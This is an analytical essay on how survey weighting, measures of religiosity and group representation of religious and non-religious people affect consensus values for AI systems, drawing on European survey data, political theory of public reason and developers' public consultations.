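Among the 20 EU members in the data, the choice of weights makes very little difference. Weighting by European Parliament seats gives a median of 0.40 and a mean of 0.48, the same as weighting by population. With equal weights, the median lies between 0.40 and 0.44 and the mean is 0.47. Permissiveness wins under all three rules, so a designer who serves only these countries could leave the argument about α unresolved, at least on this question.

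### Weights hidden in survey files

Analysts often choose between nations and persons without realising it, because survey files come with several kinds of weights.

A design weight corrects for unequal chances of selection within a country. Suppose interviewers pick households at random and then one adult in each. Someone who lives alone is certain to be chosen once her household is, while someone in a two-adult household has a 50% chance and therefore needs twice the weight. If half of the respondents live alone and the other half live in two-adult households, and 50% of the first group and 40% of the second are religious, the raw religious share is 45%. The corrected share is 43.3%. A correction of that size could move Russia, at 51%, across the line. Lera-Leri and colleagues report their country shares without mentioning survey weights.

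Design weights do not adjust for differences in population between countries. A population-size weight adjusts for them by weighting each respondent by the number of inhabitants she represents. An equal-sample weight scales every country to the same number of respondents, such as 1,000, giving each nation equal weight.

Suppose researchers interview 1,600 people in the largest of the three example countries, 1,000 in the middle one and 2,400 in the smallest, where a local foundation paid for extra interviews. As before, 62.5%, 40% and 20% favour assisted dying.

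| Weights in the pooled file | Weight of one respondent in each country | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 37.6% |
| Equal sample | 0.625, 1, 0.417 | 40.8% |
| Square root of population | 5.6, 3.9, 0.93 | 50.4% |
| Population size | 50,000, 15,000, 2,083 | 57% |

The unweighted row follows no moral principle, since the foundation's money has in effect given the smallest country almost half of the total weight. An analyst who loads the file and computes an average gets this result by default.

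An analyst who follows a survey's weighting instructions to compute a consensus for an AI system still takes a side between equal nations and equal persons. The European Social Survey, which compares attitudes in some thirty countries every two years, supplies population-size weights for analyses that combine countries. Its recent files also contain an analysis weight that already includes them, so using it counts persons more or less equally. The World Values Survey distributes a weight that brings every country to 1,000 respondents, and applying it to pooled data counts nations equally. Both weights are reasonable for comparing countries.

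## Who counts as religious, and what separating the groups shows

All the weighting rules for the European data start from the share of religious people in each country. Lera-Leri and colleagues took that share from one survey question, and a different question could have given a very different number.

### Four measures of religiosity

Researchers measure religiosity in four main ways. Affiliation means that a person names a religion as her own. Belief means that she accepts some religious claim, such as that God exists. Practice covers what she does, such as praying or going to services, and importance is how much she says religion matters in her life. A woman who belongs to her national church but attends only for funerals may count as religious only by affiliation.

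The size of the religious population in the United States varies more than threefold depending on how it is measured. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) estimates that 101 million Americans, about 30% of the population, had no religion in 2020. The other figures in the table come from a survey that Acts Social describes as if the country were a town of 100 adults.

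| Measure | Who counts as religious | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Everyone except those who don't believe in God or a universal spirit | 84% |
| Affiliation | People who name a religion | about 70% |
| Importance | People who call religion very or somewhat important | 64% |
| Practice | People who pray daily | 44% |
| Importance | People who call religion very important | 38% |
| Practice | People who attend services every week | 25% |

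The European study counts people as religious if they give either of the two higher answers on how important religion is to them. By that standard the United States would score 0.64, close to Italy's 0.66, and would count as preferring religiosity. If only "very important" counted, it would score 0.38 and count as preferring permissiveness. Polls can also get different results from much the same question. Shimron (2026), in *Gallup Poll*, reports that 47% of Americans called religion very important in Gallup's 2025 figures, nine points more than in the table.

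Denmark has a similar gap between religious affiliation and how important people find religion. At least half of Danes have an affiliation, since Denmark isn't among the ten countries and territories where Pew says most people had no religion in 2020. But only 24% find religion important in the European data, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Religion's Importance Varies Around the World* reports that 10% or fewer call it very important.

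In China, 10% of people identify with a religion, but 21% of adults who don't still burn incense to worship deities at least a few times a year. Counting them as religious would raise the religious share to about 29%.

The choice of measure matters less where nearly everyone is religious. Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025) reports that in Kenya and Sri Lanka about nine in ten adults call religion very important and virtually all have an affiliation.

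None of the measures is neutral between religions. According to Church Times, Pew Research Center suggests that its questions about prayer and the importance of religion favour Abrahamic religions such as Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Answers to questions about belief depend on which belief the interviewer asks about. In a survey of three dozen countries, Pew (2025) found that younger adults were at least as likely as older ones to believe that spirits can live in animals or in nature, whereas belief in God tends to be more common among older people.

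### How large the world's religious groups are

For worldwide comparisons, Pew Research Center sorts people by religious affiliation into seven categories. The table combines Pew's 2020 figures as reported in Christianity Daily's *Christianity's Global Share Declines, Still Largest Faith Group, Study Finds* and The Globalist. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others, using a world population of 7.8 billion.

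| Group | People in 2020 | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 2.3 billion | 28.8% |
| Muslims | 2 billion | about 26% |
| No religion | 1.9 billion | 24.2% |
| Hindus | about 1.2 billion | about 15% |
| Buddhists | 324 million | 4.1% |
| All other religions | about 170 million | 2.2% |
| Jews | 14.8 million | 0.2% |

Many people without a religion still hold religious beliefs. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that 54% of them believe in God or some universal spirit, and 69% think people have a soul as well as a body. Pew also counts people who call themselves Christians or Jews as members of those groups even if they don't believe in God.

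The worldwide figure for people without a religion also depends heavily on China, because about two thirds of them live there. Liu (2025) explains in *Pew Revises Method for Measuring Religion in China* that Pew's latest report uses a revised method for measuring religious affiliation there. If Chinese people who burn incense to deities counted as religious, the world's share without a religion would fall from 24% to about 21%.

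### Is "permissiveness" the right label?

The European study labels the people who find religion important "religiosity" and the rest "permissiveness". In a footnote, Lera-Leri and colleagues prefer "permissiveness" to "secularism" as a name for the second value because "permissiveness" relates specifically to sexual freedom, and their data concern divorce and homosexual couples.

But the question that sorts people into the two groups is only about religion. Someone who finds religion unimportant has said nothing about sexual freedom. The questions about divorce and homosexual parents are supposed to show whether she is permissive, so using the label assumes the answer in advance.

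In the country table, the labels "religious" and "non-religious" are often a poor guide to how people judge homosexual parents. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores are more favourable, non-religious Azerbaijanis score −0.85 and non-religious Georgians −0.60, while religious Swedes score 0.44 and religious Danes 0.25. Non-religious people, the group expected to be more permissive, have a negative score in 18 of the 34 countries, and religious people have a positive score in 13. Religious Swedes score higher than non-religious people do in 27 of the countries, including Germany and Britain.

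Estonia and Portugal show how misleading a national preference can be. Only 26% of Estonians find religion important, so the study records a strong preference for permissiveness, but even non-religious Estonians score −0.23 on homosexual parents. In Portugal, 67% find religion important, so the study records a preference for religiosity, but religious Portuguese score 0.11. Averaged over everyone, Estonia scores about −0.31 and Portugal about 0.14, which makes Estonia much less permissive than Portugal on this question.

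The label works better for divorce, which non-religious people judge negatively in only five countries: Albania, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Montenegro.

The labels are also easy to mix up. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues sorted the countries into a religious-leaning group, mostly in Eastern Europe, and a permissive-leaning group, mostly Western. They write that the religious-leaning group judges both divorce and homosexual parents more favourably, but they seem to have mixed up the two groups, because the country scores show the opposite.

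"Secularism" would have been a better name, and "finds religion unimportant" would be even more accurate. With that wording, an AI developer would be less likely to read the consensus preference of 0.495 as European support for permissiveness.

### Countries differ more than the two groups do

Separating religious from non-religious people captures a real difference. In each of the 34 countries, non-religious people view divorce more favourably than religious people do. They also view homosexual parents more favourably in every country except Azerbaijan, where the two groups' views are nearly the same.

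On homosexual parents, the average gap between religious and non-religious people in the same country is 0.19. The gap is largest in Croatia, where religious people score −0.41 and non-religious people −0.02, and it is close to zero in Armenia and Russia. The differences between countries are much larger. Religious people's scores range from −0.83 in Azerbaijan to 0.54 in Iceland, a spread of 1.37. Non-religious people in the same two countries are even further apart, at −0.85 and 0.70.

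Comparing an average gap with the distance between two extremes exaggerates the contrast. A fairer method takes all 68 scores, two per country, and asks how much of their variance comes from each source. Giving every score equal weight produces these figures:

| Source of the variance | Homosexual parents | Divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between countries | 94% | 78% |
| Average difference between religious and non-religious people | 5% | 20% |
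| Differences in the size of that gap between countries | 1% | 2% |

A group's country predicts its average view of homosexual parents far better than whether its members find religion important. Religion makes more difference to views on divorce. In Poland, where religious and non-religious people differ most on divorce, religious people score −0.17 and non-religious people 0.34.

"Religious" may mean something different in each country, which could explain part of the gap between them. Perhaps religious Danes are mostly people who find religion fairly important, while religious Georgians are devout. But differences in devotion can't explain why non-religious people also differ so much between countries. The 6% of Georgians who find religion unimportant are far less favourable to homosexual parents than religious Danes are, even though they might be expected to be unusually liberal, given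 how religious their country is. Law, history and the opinions of the people around them probably matter more than devotion.

These percentages are group averages, and individuals within each group differ much more than the averages do. The data are also several years old. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* dates this wave of the European survey to 2017–2021, and the next wave was planned for 2026, according to CORS's *European Values Study*.

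### Which religious people carry the most weight?

When Lera-Leri and colleagues separate the groups and weight countries by population, they give the judgement of a country's religious people the weight of its whole population, including everyone who isn't religious. Neither the 2022 paper nor its 2024 extension discusses this problem.

Germany had about 83.8 million inhabitants in 2020, of whom 36%, or 30.2 million, would count as religious. Poland had 37.9 million, of whom 80%, or 30.3 million, would count. The two countries have almost the same number of religious people, but weighting by whole population gives the German religious judgement 2.2 times the weight of the Polish one. Religious Germans judge homosexual parents at 0.20 and religious Poles at −0.49. The average for these two countries alone is −0.01 with whole-population weights and −0.15 if each religious person counts equally.

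The fewer religious people a country has, the more weight each one gets. A religious Czech has about four times the weight of a religious Georgian. The distortion is larger among the non-religious, where a Georgian has 13 times the weight of a Czech. Some 240,000 non-religious Georgians are weighted as if they were 4 million people. If Georgia's sample was of average size, their score is based on about 100 respondents.

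To count each religious person equally, one weights a country's religious judgement by the number of religious people in it. If country i has nᵢ inhabitants, a religious share rᵢ and a religious judgement aᵢ, the consensus at p = 2 is

Σ nᵢrᵢaᵢ / Σ nᵢrᵢ

The non-religious judgement uses 1 − rᵢ instead of rᵢ. The last two columns of the table below are new calculations from the country scores and approximate 2020 populations, all with p = 2.

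| Judgement | Population weights, published | Population weights, recalculated | Weights by size of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexual parents, religious people | −0.128 | −0.144 | −0.228 |
| Homosexual parents, non-religious people | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.117 |
| Divorce, religious people | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.068 |
| Divorce, non-religious people | 0.400 | 0.394 | 0.434 |

The recalculation doesn't exactly reproduce the published figures, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. Counting each group by its own size makes religious Europeans appear less favourable to both actions and non-religious Europeans more favourable. On homosexual parents, the gap between the two groups grows from 0.178 to 0.345.

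With population weights, the gap in attitudes to homosexual parents between religious and non-religious Europeans is the average difference between the two groups within the same country. Weighting by group size nearly doubles the gap, because religious people live disproportionately in countries where everyone is less favourable, such as Romania and Poland. About half of the larger gap therefore reflects where people live rather than their attitude to religion.

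Weighting by group size shows what Europe's religious people think on average, while the gap within countries shows how much religious people differ from their compatriots. The published weights suit the comparison within countries, although the results appear as the judgements of religious and non-religious Europe.

With p = 1, the changes are larger. The recalculated judgement of homosexual parents moves from −0.09 to about −0.2 among religious people and from 0.12 to 0.39 among non-religious people. (The −0.2 is only approximate, because small changes in the population figures could move it anywhere between −0.27 and −0.15.)

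The correction hardly affects a system that merges the two groups again at p = 2. The sum of the groups' judgements of homosexual parents, each multiplied by the group's share of the population, is −0.053 with population weights and −0.052 with weights by group size, because the two shifts cancel out. But the correction would matter to a developer who gave religious and non-religious users separate versions of an assistant, because the religious version would start from a judgement of −0.23 instead of −0.14.

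### What gets lost in a two-way split

A single religious score combines all of a country's faiths. Bosnia and Herzegovina has large Muslim, Orthodox and Catholic communities, but its religious people get one score, −0.46 for homosexual parents, which would not show any disagreement among the three communities.

Sorting people by denomination would not necessarily explain much more. Poland and Spain are both historically Catholic, yet the average scores of their religious people on homosexual parents differ by 0.64. Azerbaijan is mostly Muslim and its neighbours Armenia and Georgia are mostly Christian, but religious people in all three countries average between −0.83 and −0.71. These national averages can't show how Catholics and Muslims in the same city differ. That would require the individual answers, which Lera-Leri and colleagues combined into averages.

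Small religions barely affect the religious score. If a religion has 5% of a country's religious people and all its members moved from −1 to 1, the score would rise by only 0.1. In a sample of 1,660 people of whom half are religious, that religion would have about 40 respondents, too few for a reliable score of its own. Pew's worldwide categories don't separate small religions either, since Sikhs, Jains, Baha'is and Zoroastrians all belong to "other religions".

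The split also treats moderately religious people as though they were devout. In Britain, 38% find religion important, but according to Pew no more than 10% call it very important. The surveys differ in date and wording, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that religion is only moderately important to most of the British people the study counts as religious. Suppose the devout 10% rated homosexual parents at −0.6 and the moderate 28% rated them at 0.4. The religious score would be 0.14. An AI system that relied on this score would treat religious people as mildly approving, even though those who care most about religion strongly disapprove.

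Respondents chose among four answers, so researchers could keep four groups instead of two. A Briton who finds religion "quite important" would then no longer share a score with someone who organises her life around it. However, the samples would be smaller, and in Georgia the roughly 100 non-religious respondents would have to be divided again.

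## Whether religious and non-religious citizens should be represented separately

Lera-Leri and colleagues calculated separate judgements for religious and non-religious people, but this gave neither group any power over the result. People who worry that an average gives too little weight to believers, or to unbelievers, may want more than separate calculations. "Separate representation" can mean recording each group's views separately, giving each group a weight of its own, or letting a group veto answers on matters central to its faith.

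In the earlier example of 100 million people, 85% of the 60 million non-religious people and 15% of the 40 million religious people would let doctors help terminally ill patients to die. If designers record the two groups separately but count every person equally, the overall share in favour is still 57% and the answer is still yes. But they can see that the two groups disagree, and they might have the AI system explain both positions. If each group has half the total weight, the result is a tie, and each religious person counts one and a half times as much as a non-religious one. If religious people have a veto and use it, the answer can't be yes, however many non-religious people are in favour.

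A group's weight affects every question, including those unrelated to religion, while a veto applies to only a few questions but is decisive on them. Recording the groups separately takes little effort and takes nothing away from anyone, so the serious disputes are about weights and vetoes.

### Groups that always lose

The argument about permanent minorities, raised earlier for small nations, also applies to religious groups within a country, and it supports protecting unbelievers as well as believers. In Poland, 80% of people find religion important. Religious Poles score −0.17 on divorce in the European data and non-religious Poles score 0.34, so the average over everyone is about −0.07. If the two groups had equal weight, the average would be about 0.09, which would put Poland in favour of divorce.

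The argument is weaker for Europe as a whole, because religious Europeans are hardly a bloc. Religious Danes and religious Georgians disagree about homosexual parents far more than religious and non-religious people do in any single country. A single weight for all religious Europeans would therefore represent a group with no common position.

Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) makes the best-known liberal case for treating groups differently. He argues that people choose how to live from the options their culture gives them, so members of a minority are less free if the majority can undermine their culture at will. Fairness may then require group-differentiated rights, which people have because of the group they belong to. Examples are self-government for a nation within a state, reserved seats in parliament, and a law that lets Sikhs ride motorcycles without a helmet.

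Kymlicka would let groups protect themselves against outsiders' decisions, but not restrict the freedom of their own members. A veto that stopped an AI tutor from showing Muslim pupils pictures of Muhammad might count as protection, but one that stopped it from telling them that people sometimes leave Islam would restrict their freedom. His theory fits nations and ethnic groups better than "the religious" or "the non-religious", who don't share a language or a set of customs that could die out.

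### The same word in different traditions

Recording religious and non-religious views separately may also be more accurate, because one word can mean different things in different traditions. Campaigners for assisted dying speak of dying with dignity. The Catholic Church opposes assisted dying because it believes that every human life has a dignity that illness cannot reduce. Both sides would tell a survey interviewer that dignity is very important, so a consensus that ranked dignity first would not settle whether doctors may help patients die.

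In *Bringing Religious Values Into Design*, Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues (2026) examined how well outsiders understand a tradition's values. They interviewed eight software engineers with no strong religious identity and eight theologians who specialised in Catholic Social Teaching, the Church's doctrine on human dignity and the good of society. Participants received a handout on six of its principles and short descriptions of seven designs for social media and five for language models. The interviewer asked which designs they would choose for each principle, and why.

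The theologians and engineers often agreed. Everyone in both groups connected subsidiarity, the principle of deciding things at the most local level possible, with small online communities. But when they discussed language models, four theologians and only one engineer mentioned that the principle also requires higher levels to step in sometimes for the common good. One theologian said he did not see subsidiarity "simply as a value of decentralization". An engineer who knew only about the preference for local decisions might let every community adjust a model as it liked and overlook the common limits.

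The engineers' understanding was narrower than the theologians', but not mistaken. The evidence that the two groups chose differently is also limited. Three of the 72 comparisons between their choices were statistically significant, and a 5% threshold can produce about that many by chance, though the researchers' test tends to produce fewer in such small groups. The theologians chose more designs overall, which may be a habit of their profession. Conwill and colleagues also interviewed a historian of Catholic Social Teaching by mistake. She chose almost none of the designs, although she seemed to understand the principles much as the theologians did.

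Nearly all participants lived in the United States, and the researchers suggest that Catholic principles may translate easily into secular ones there. A tradition that engineers know less well might produce larger gaps, but that is a guess. Even a much stronger result would only support asking believers what their answers mean, not giving those answers extra weight.

### Power-sharing in Belgium and Lebanon

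Some deeply divided countries give groups weights and vetoes. The political scientist Arend Lijphart called this consociational democracy and set out its features in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). The leaders of all the main groups govern together, and each group can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests. Groups receive seats and public jobs roughly in proportion to their size, and as far as possible each group runs its own affairs, such as schools.

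Belgium shares power between language groups. Apart from the prime minister, its cabinet must have as many French-speaking as Dutch-speaking ministers, although Dutch speakers are the majority. If three quarters of one language group in parliament declare that a bill would seriously damage relations between the communities, parliament suspends it and the cabinet has 30 days to recommend how to proceed. A similar rule for an AI system could make designers consult a group again before they adopt a principle that most of its members reject. This is much easier to defend than a veto because it delays a decision without letting one group dictate it.

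Lebanon shares power between religious groups. Christians and Muslims each have 64 of the 128 seats in parliament, and the law divides each half among denominations. Before a 1989 agreement, the ratio was six Christians to five Muslims. The state has not held a census since 1932, so nobody knows exactly how far the quotas differ from each group's share of the population.

Lijphart thought power-sharing in Lebanon worked fairly well until civil war broke out in 1975. Critics say the rigid quotas helped cause the war, while defenders blame interference from neighbouring countries. It is hard to settle this from the record, because countries tend to share power this way when they are already at risk of violence.

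The comparison with an AI system is loose. Lijphart's system depends on leaders who meet, bargain and give way on one issue to win on another, which survey respondents can't do. Divided countries also accept deadlock and unequal votes to keep the peace, but a dispute over a chatbot's values is unlikely to start a civil war, so there is less reason to accept them here.

### When a faith divides into three

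Lebanon's fixed halves solve a problem that arises when every group has the same weight. Suppose the 40 million religious people in the example belong to one faith, which then divides into three equally large denominations with identical views. Each denomination has a weight of 1, so the faith's weight rises from 1 to 3. Its share of the total weight rises from a half to three quarters, and average support for assisted dying falls from 50% to 32.5%, although nobody has changed their mind.

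The reward for splitting is smaller if weights depend on size. If a group with n members has a weight of n^α, splitting into k equal parts multiplies its total weight by

k × (n/k)^α / n^α = k^(1 − α)

A split into three therefore multiplies the weight by 3 if groups count equally (α = 0), by about 1.7 with square-root weights (α = 0.5), and by 1 if weight is proportional to size (α = 1). In the example, with the average as the rule, this gives:

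| Weight of each group | Average yes share, one faith | Average yes share, three denominations |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 32.5% |
| Square root of size | 53.5% | 44.0% |
| Reduced for similar views | 50% | 50% |
| Proportional to size | 57% | 57% |

Weighting groups by size removes the reward, but it also defeats the purpose of representing them separately. Counting persons gives the same 57%, so the religious minority loses just as it would have without separate representation. It does even worse with the median (p = 1), because the non-religious group has 60% of the weight. The consensus is then that group's own share, 85%, and the religious answers have no effect.

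Giving less weight to groups with similar views adapts an idea from voting theory. A voting rule satisfies "independence of clones" if adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't affect the outcome. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) applies this test to language models that learn from human ratings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the standard method fails it, because near-copies of one answer can change the scores of other answers. Both papers deal with duplicate answers, not duplicate groups of people, but the remedy for groups can be similar.

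One formula sets a group's weight at 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every group, including itself, where 1 means identical views and 0 means nothing in common. Three identical denominations then have a weight of one third each, so a faith gains no weight by splitting into them. If the denominations are only 0.5 similar to each other, each has a weight of one half, and the faith's total rises to 1.5.

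This works fully only because the table assumes no similarity between religious and non-religious people. If their similarity is 0.3, a split into three identical denominations still lowers the average from 50% to 40.7%, because each new denomination also reduces the weight of the non-religious group. Designers could treat only nearly identical groups as copies, but then they would have to decide how similar groups must be to count as copies.

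A worse problem is that similarity weights penalise agreement. If Catholics and Muslims reach the same view of assisted dying from different scriptures and arguments, both groups are given less weight, as though one had copied the other. Groups would also have a reason to exaggerate their differences.

Fixing a total for each broad tradition and dividing it among denominations, as Lebanon does, is more robust, because a split then only redistributes weight within the tradition. But someone still has to choose the broad traditions. If the Pew Research Center's seven worldwide categories had equal weights, 2.3 billion Christians and 14.8 million Jews would, as groups, each have one seventh of the total. If Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians were listed separately, Christians would have a third. Non-religious people could gain in the same way, since American surveys often divide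 them into atheists, agnostics and people who are "nothing in particular".

### Who speaks for the believers?

Reserving power for particular groups also tends to freeze people's identities. An atheist from a Maronite Christian family who wants to enter Lebanon's parliament has to run for a Maronite seat. A survey can reduce this problem by asking people their religion each time, or it can avoid religious labels and group people by their answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), an experiment in which members of the public helped to write principles for a language model, grouped people by their answers. It left out statements that lacked agreement across opinion groups, including one that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty first. This gave each opinion group something close to a veto without requiring anyone to be listed as a believer.

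Susan Moller Okin raised a more serious objection in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). She argued that group rights often strengthen the people who already have power within a group, typically older men, at the expense of women and girls. Political theorists call such disadvantaged members "minorities within minorities".

Ayelet Shachar discusses a case of this kind in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001). Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, and had married an outsider. The tribe refused to accept her children as members, although it accepted the children of men who had married outsiders. In 1978 the US Supreme Court let the rule stand, largely out of respect for the tribe's self-government.

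One reply is that members who object can leave. Okin answered that girls often can't, because they may have less schooling, no money of their own and no life outside the group.

The objection is much stronger against vetoes than against weights, as long as the group's position comes from a survey rather than a leader. In the example, 6 million religious people favour assisted dying. If religious people have half of the total weight, each of them, including these dissenters, counts one and a half times as much as a non-religious person. But if a council of clergy holds a veto, it can block assisted dying in the name of members who favour it. A vote among all members would be fairer to the dissenters, though the other 34 million would still decide on their behalf.

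Shachar proposes dividing authority so that neither the religious group nor the state controls a whole area of life. For instance, religious authorities might decide who counts as married within the faith, while the state decides how a divorcing couple shares its property. A similar division would suit AI systems. A religious group could have the final say on how a system describes the group's doctrine, but not on whether the system explains to a woman how to leave her marriage or her church.

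### Why religion and not class, language or region?

Poor people, speakers of small languages and people in remote regions can also lose again and again. Anyone who wants special standing for religious groups therefore needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to these other groups.

Conscience is the best candidate for a difference that would justify separate representation. Many believers think they have duties to God that no majority can cancel, so a rule that requires them to break such a duty does more than disappoint them. Most regional or economic interests are not like this. But a pacifist who doesn't believe in God may feel just as bound. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the US Supreme Court extended exemption from combat to objectors whose beliefs filled a place in their lives parallel to that of belief in God.

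The argument from conscience also supports less than a group weight or a veto. A Catholic doctor's conscience gives her a reason to refuse to take part in an assisted death, but not obviously a reason to control what an AI system tells someone else's patient. She might reply that helping someone to die wrongs the patient, but that is a claim about what is right for everyone, not a request to protect her own conscience. An exemption for individuals with deep objections, religious or not, seems to answer the argument better than giving believers extra power as a group.

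### Religious reasons for rules that bind everyone

Believers who are given no special weight can still bring religious reasons into a common decision. Political philosophers have long disputed whether such reasons may justify rules for people who don't share the faith. One side defends public reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, this requires the rules of common life to be justifiable or acceptable to everyone over whom they claim authority.

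The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory* describes an imaginary voter, Rick, who wants to criminalise homosexual relations. The only argument he finds convincing is that such relations violate a natural order established by God. He knows that many people have no reason to accept this, so he offers them other arguments that he thinks are bad. Defenders of public reason object more to his willingness to coerce people for reasons they can't be expected to share than to the policy itself.

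Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, asks people who propose fundamental political rules to think it at least reasonable for others to accept those rules as free and equal citizens. They may give religious arguments at any time, provided that in due course they also give political reasons that are sufficient on their own, a condition Rawls calls the proviso. He treats a secular philosophical argument that homosexual relations are degrading in the same way as a religious one, because neither rests on political values that citizens can share, such as equal basic liberties.

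The Immanent Frame's *Inclusion and accountability in the public sphere* explains that Jürgen Habermas requires non-religious reasons only in formal institutions such as parliaments, courts and ministries. In ordinary public debate, believers may give purely religious reasons and hope that somebody translates them into non-religious terms, and secular citizens must help with the translation. His own example of a successful translation is turning the belief that God created humans in his image into the idea that all humans have equal dignity.

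The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff rejects this approach entirely. In *Rights and Wrongs, an Interview with Nicholas Wolterstorff* (2008), he says that Americans share too few principles to settle their basic political issues by appealing to them. He thinks believers may decide and argue on religious grounds, though they should aim at justice and the common good. He and other critics also think the approach burdens believers more than secular citizens. A secular liberal can usually state her real reasons, while a believer may have to find a second set or drop a cause that she thinks God requires her to support. Habermas's version still has this effect, since it keeps religious reasons out of parliament unless someone has translated them.

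Rawls's defenders can point out that a strict utilitarian also has to find a second set of reasons. *Rawls and Habermas on religion and public reason* argues that Rawls's view, properly understood, doesn't burden believers unfairly, and that most commentators see no essential difference between his position and Habermas's. Holst and Molander, in *Jürgen Habermas on Public Reason and Religion*, examine whether believers carry the heavier burden that Habermas wants to compensate them for. The rule seems even-handed in form, but in practice it probably burdens a devout person more than a secular liberal, whose convictions are already close to the permitted reasons. A rule that let the largest faith legislate from scripture would burden members of other faiths even more.

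Defenders of public reason must also decide whose acceptance counts. The Islamist writer Sayyid Qutb had serious theological reasons to reject a broad right to religious freedom. If a law is legitimate only when every thoughtful person has reason to accept it, then a law protecting that right is illegitimate. Defenders can ask what Qutb would accept if he were better informed, but he would answer that better-informed people would accept the authority of the Quran. Rawls instead calls doctrines unreasonable if they deny others equal basic liberties, which protects religious freedom but excludes some believers from the agreement.

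Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier propose that a coercive law is legitimate if each citizen has sufficient reason to accept it from her own point of view, religious or secular, even if their reasons differ. This treats believers more equally than requiring shared reasons, but it potentially lets people with any point of view veto a law, and Qutb's objection to religious freedom would count like any other. It also assumes that having no law needs no justification. An AI system that patients ask about assisted dying has no such default, because refusing to answer is also a choice that someone may object to.

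### May an AI system's principles rest on religion?

Rawls would not apply public reason to most AI systems. He confines it to judges, officials, candidates for office and citizens voting on fundamental questions, and explicitly excludes churches, universities and "media of any kind". A church may therefore build a Catholic chatbot, just as it may publish a Catholic newspaper. The same freedom extends to a general-purpose model that people can choose whether to use, but not to a medical chatbot that public clinics require patients to use, because that chatbot helps exercise state power.

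*Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses public reason more loosely, as one source of criteria for judging the written principles that guide a language model. This goes beyond the limits Rawls set, but it is reasonable for a model that people can't easily avoid.

A principle for an AI system can have religious supporters and still be justified on non-religious grounds. A Christian might want the system to refuse to help users humiliate people, on the grounds that everyone bears the image of God, while an atheist might want the same rule because people are equals. An atheist has no comparable reason to accept a rule that the system must describe divorce as a sin. A rule that it must describe prayer as superstition fails for the same reason, since it rests on a secular doctrine that believers reject.

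A consensus value system doesn't apply this test, because surveys usually record answers and not reasons. Some of the 34 million religious opponents of assisted dying in the example may be thinking of God's law, and others of old people who feel pressure to die. Discarding answers given for religious reasons would deny those people a say, and it would be unfair unless researchers also examined everyone else's reasons. Designers can avoid this by applying Habermas's filter to the finished principles instead of the respondents. People could answer in whatever terms they like, and the designers would have to find shared reasons for any principle they wrote into a system that exercises public power. Developers would then do much of the translating, and they should check their versions with believers, given how much the engineers in Conwill and colleagues' study left out.

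Shared reasons don't always settle a question. On assisted dying, one side can appeal to the freedom to decide about one's own life and the other to the protection of vulnerable patients, and both are political values in Rawls's sense. Rawls expects such deadlocks and thinks citizens should then vote for the balance of political values they find most reasonable. An AI developer who followed him would still have to decide whose votes to count and how much weight to give each.

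## Whom developers have consulted, and whose values current models resemble

AI developers have occasionally asked members of the public how models should behave, and each time they had to choose the participants and a rule for combining their answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a consultation about the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, collects people's preferences between chatbot answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers a series of international discussions about AI.

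| Exercise | Participants | Countries | Characteristics the organisers list | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 1,002 adults | United States | Age, gender, income, region | A research model trained on the public's principles |
| OpenAI's consultation | About 1,000 | 19 | Age, gender, race, education, AI use | Proposed changes to the Model Spec, some of them adopted |
| Meta's survey | 15,000 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Age, gender, education, region, and race in the US | A comparison with 21 models |
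| Meta's Community Alignment dataset | 3,603 | The same five | Age, gender and ethnicity, for 2,215 of them | Open data for training models |
| Global Dialogues | More than 6,000 | 70 | "Representative sample of the globe" | Open data |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta don't include religion among the characteristics they list. A sample that matches a country's ages and regions will probably contain roughly the right number of believers, but it can easily miss small faiths. Unless the organisers ask about religion, nobody can check whether a faith's members answered differently.

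### Agreement across opinion groups

Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In the 2023 experiment, participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive proposals. A program then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement as follows:

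group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Multiplying the shares gives the two groups equal influence, although one had 708 members and the other 386. (These numbers come from the paper's chart and add up to more than the 1,002 participants.) A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller one scores 0.60, while a statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. Overall support is about 86% in both cases, but only the second statement would have made it into the constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's.

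*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this procedure "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly fair. At a cut-off of 0.723, a statement needs the support of at least 72% of each group, so a bare majority isn't enough. But a quarter of a group can still be outvoted, and the rule doesn't protect a minority too small to form a group. A religion followed by 1% of Americans would have had about ten members in the sample.

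Splitting a group also increases its influence under this rule, just as it does when denominations get equal weights. If 95% of group A and 76% of group B support one statement, and the two shares are reversed for another, both statements score 0.722. If the program had divided group B into two groups with identical views, B's share would count twice. With no votes changed, the first statement would score 0.549 and the second, which B prefers, would score 0.686.

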